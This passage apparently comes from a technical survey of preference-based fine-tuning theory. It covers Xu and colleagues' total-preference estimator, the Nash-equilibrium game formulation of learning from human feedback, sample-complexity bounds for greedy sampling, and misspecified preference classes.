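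Xu and colleagues then maximize the estimate, minus β times the KL divergence, over a policy class. Let v measure the complexity of the class. Without assuming the Bradley–Terry model, they prove that the best policy in the class has a total preference higher than the learned policy's by at most order

β + √(v/n) + v/n + ‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖ · ‖p̂ − p‖.

The last term is the product of the two root-mean-square errors. The β appears because training includes a KL penalty but the gap is measured without one. If π_ref is known and the benchmark also includes the penalty, the KL terms cancel and β drops out, apart from the error of sampling prompts. Of the agnostic benchmarks discussed here, this is the only one whose guarantee was originally proved for comparison data with a KL penalty in training.

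The theorem depends heavily on coverage, because it assumes that every policy in the class stays within a constant factor of π_ref. That constant is hidden in the bound. If a policy always gives a response that has a probability of one in a million under π_ref, that response needs a weight of a million, and the variance of the estimate grows with the weight. The practical version clips these weights, which brings back some of the bias.

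Xu and colleagues tested the estimator's double robustness on generated film reviews, for which they could compute the true total preference of a trained policy (0.681). They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference policy with an untuned model, or both. Only the estimator with both replaced kept a large error, which barely fell after 800 samples. In summarization, with GPT-4o as judge, their policy won between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons against seven variants of DPO. On the HH dialogues, their policy beat one trained on a reward model 57% of the time when it used a Bradley–Terry preference model, and was about level with DPO.

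Total preference also differs from expected reward. It is the average win probability against the reference policy, so without a penalty its maximizer is the Borda winner of the previous section. In the college-admissions example with a uniform reference policy, never mentioning the grant has the highest total preference (52.8%) but the lowest average utility, so a developer who estimated total preference without bias would only become more certain of the wrong answer.

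### A game instead of a reward

Total preference depends on a fixed opponent. In the previous section's cycle of X, Y and Z, if the reference policy mostly outputs X, Z is the best response, even though Y usually beats Z. The Nash approach replaces this opponent with one that can adapt.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* adopts a game from Munos and colleagues (2023), who introduced Nash learning from human feedback, and Ye and colleagues (2024). Two players choose policies π₁ and π₂. Writing P(π₁ ≻ π₂) for the probability that a response from π₁ beats one from π₂, the first player maximizes and the second minimizes

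J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − β·KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + β·KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref),

averaged over prompts. The game has a unique equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy π_N. Against a fixed opponent, the first player faces an ordinary KL-regularized problem in which the reward of y is its probability of beating that opponent. The best reply is a Gibbs policy, so the equilibrium satisfies

π_N(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(P(y ≻ π_N | x)/β).

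This is a fixed-point equation, since π_N appears on both sides. For the cycle with a uniform reference policy, the solution gives each response one third of the time, whichever pairs annotators compared most. The natural measure of a policy's failure is how far its value falls below the equilibrium value of ½ when its opponent replies as well as possible. This gap is 0.24 for the policy from the previous section that gave X 76% of the time at β = 0.5.

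The benchmark is now a win rate, which changes the optimal policy even when a true reward exists. In the opening section's two-response case, the Gibbs policy for the true reward gives the good response 86% of the time at β = 0.25. The equilibrium policy at the same β gives the good response only 22% of the time, because a reward difference of 1 raises the win probability against any opponent by only 0.23. A smaller β would make the equilibrium match the Gibbs policy exactly in this case, but with more than two responses no single β does so in general, because large reward differences add little to a win rate that is already near one.

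In the college example, the pooled win rates from the previous section form a slight cycle, because the two near-ties favour the more detailed response while "no mention" clearly beats "full explanation". As β goes to zero, the equilibrium puts 98% of its probability on "one sentence", whereas average utility favours "full explanation" and total preference favours "no mention". The equilibrium favours "one sentence" only at very small β. At β = 0.1 with a uniform reference policy, "no mention" leads with 42%.

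### How fast the equilibrium can be learned

In each round, the online algorithm in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, fits a preference function to all the data by maximum likelihood, and moves to the equilibrium of the fitted game. It works without an uncertainty bonus because win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so every candidate equilibrium gives each response at least exp(−1/β) times its reference probability. The algorithm can therefore still sample any response that the reference policy can produce.

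For a class of N preference functions, the regret over T rounds is at most of order exp(1/β)·d_E·log(NT/δ), where d_E is an eluder dimension, as in the online theorem for known misspecification. Under Bradley–Terry, the same bound holds with a reward class in place of the preference class. With a fixed dataset, reaching a gap of g takes on the order of 1/g comparisons for both general preferences and Bradley–Terry, whereas the earlier bound of Ye and colleagues for general preferences was on the order of 1/g². In simulations with six responses and β = 1, the greedy method's regret grew at about the same rate as the optimistic methods' regret and ended slightly higher.

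The constants for fixed data look far worse for general preferences. The theorem requires

(8/β)·(exp(2/β) + (4/β²)·exp(8/β)) · C·log(N/δ)/g

comparisons, where C measures how well the data cover pairs from the reference policy. For Bradley–Terry rewards the leading factor is (6/β)·exp(2/β + 1).

The factor exp(8/β) can be avoided. Let π̂ be the equilibrium of the fitted preference function P̂. Since any policy beats itself exactly half the time, the gap of π̂ in the game equals

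max over π of [P(π ≻ π̂) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)] − [P(π̂ ≻ π̂) − β·KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref)].

This is the regularized gap of an ordinary problem with true reward P(y ≻ π̂). By the fixed-point equation, π̂ is the Gibbs policy for the fitted reward P̂(y ≻ π̂). The published proof uses a second best reply, which creates the large factor. Combining the identity with the paper's own lemmas instead gives a leading factor of (4/β)·exp(2/β).

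| β | General preferences, published | General preferences, from the identity | Bradley–Terry, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95,000 | 30 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 × 10⁹ | 440 | 1,800 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 × 10³⁹ | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ | 7.9 × 10¹⁰ |

Each table entry is a factor that multiplies C·log(N/δ)/g. The gap g is measured in win rate for general preferences and in reward for Bradley–Terry, so the columns are not strictly comparable. But there is no sign that preference cycles make learning fundamentally slower, except through the size of the class.

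### Realizability moves to another class

All these rates assume that the learner's class contains the true preference function. This is weaker than assuming a linear reward if the class is larger, but it still requires the model to be well specified. A class that allows any preferences among 1,000 responses to a prompt has 499,500 free win probabilities, compared with 999 free reward differences in a Bradley–Terry model with an unrestricted reward. To learn from a realistic amount of data, the developer has to restrict the class again, for example by using features of pairs of responses, and the restricted class may exclude the true preference function.

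*Beyond RLHF* (2025) moves the assumption to the policy. It starts from a target language model π_T, without a prior notion of reward, and assumes that people prefer y to y′ with probability

π_T(y|x)^γ / (π_T(y|x)^γ + π_T(y′|x)^γ), for some γ > 0.

If the policy class contains the target, three training methods converge to it in KL divergence at a rate of order 1/n. But the formula is still a Bradley–Terry model with reward γ·log π_T, so it excludes preference cycles. According to the paper, the framework can be extended to general preferences.

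When the preference class is misspecified, the identity for the game still applies. If the fitted win probabilities are within ε̂ of the true ones for every pair, the gap is at most

min{ε̂, ε̂²/(2β)}.

As with rewards, ε̂ is the error of the fitted function, so it includes any misspecification amplification. Disagreement-based regression would limit the amplification here too. If some function in the class is within ε_P of every true win probability and the compared responses come from the reference policy, combining the two analyses gives a long-run gap of at most 17ε_P²/β. Neither paper states this result, and the bound applies only with well over exp(2/β)·log(N)/ε_P² comparisons.
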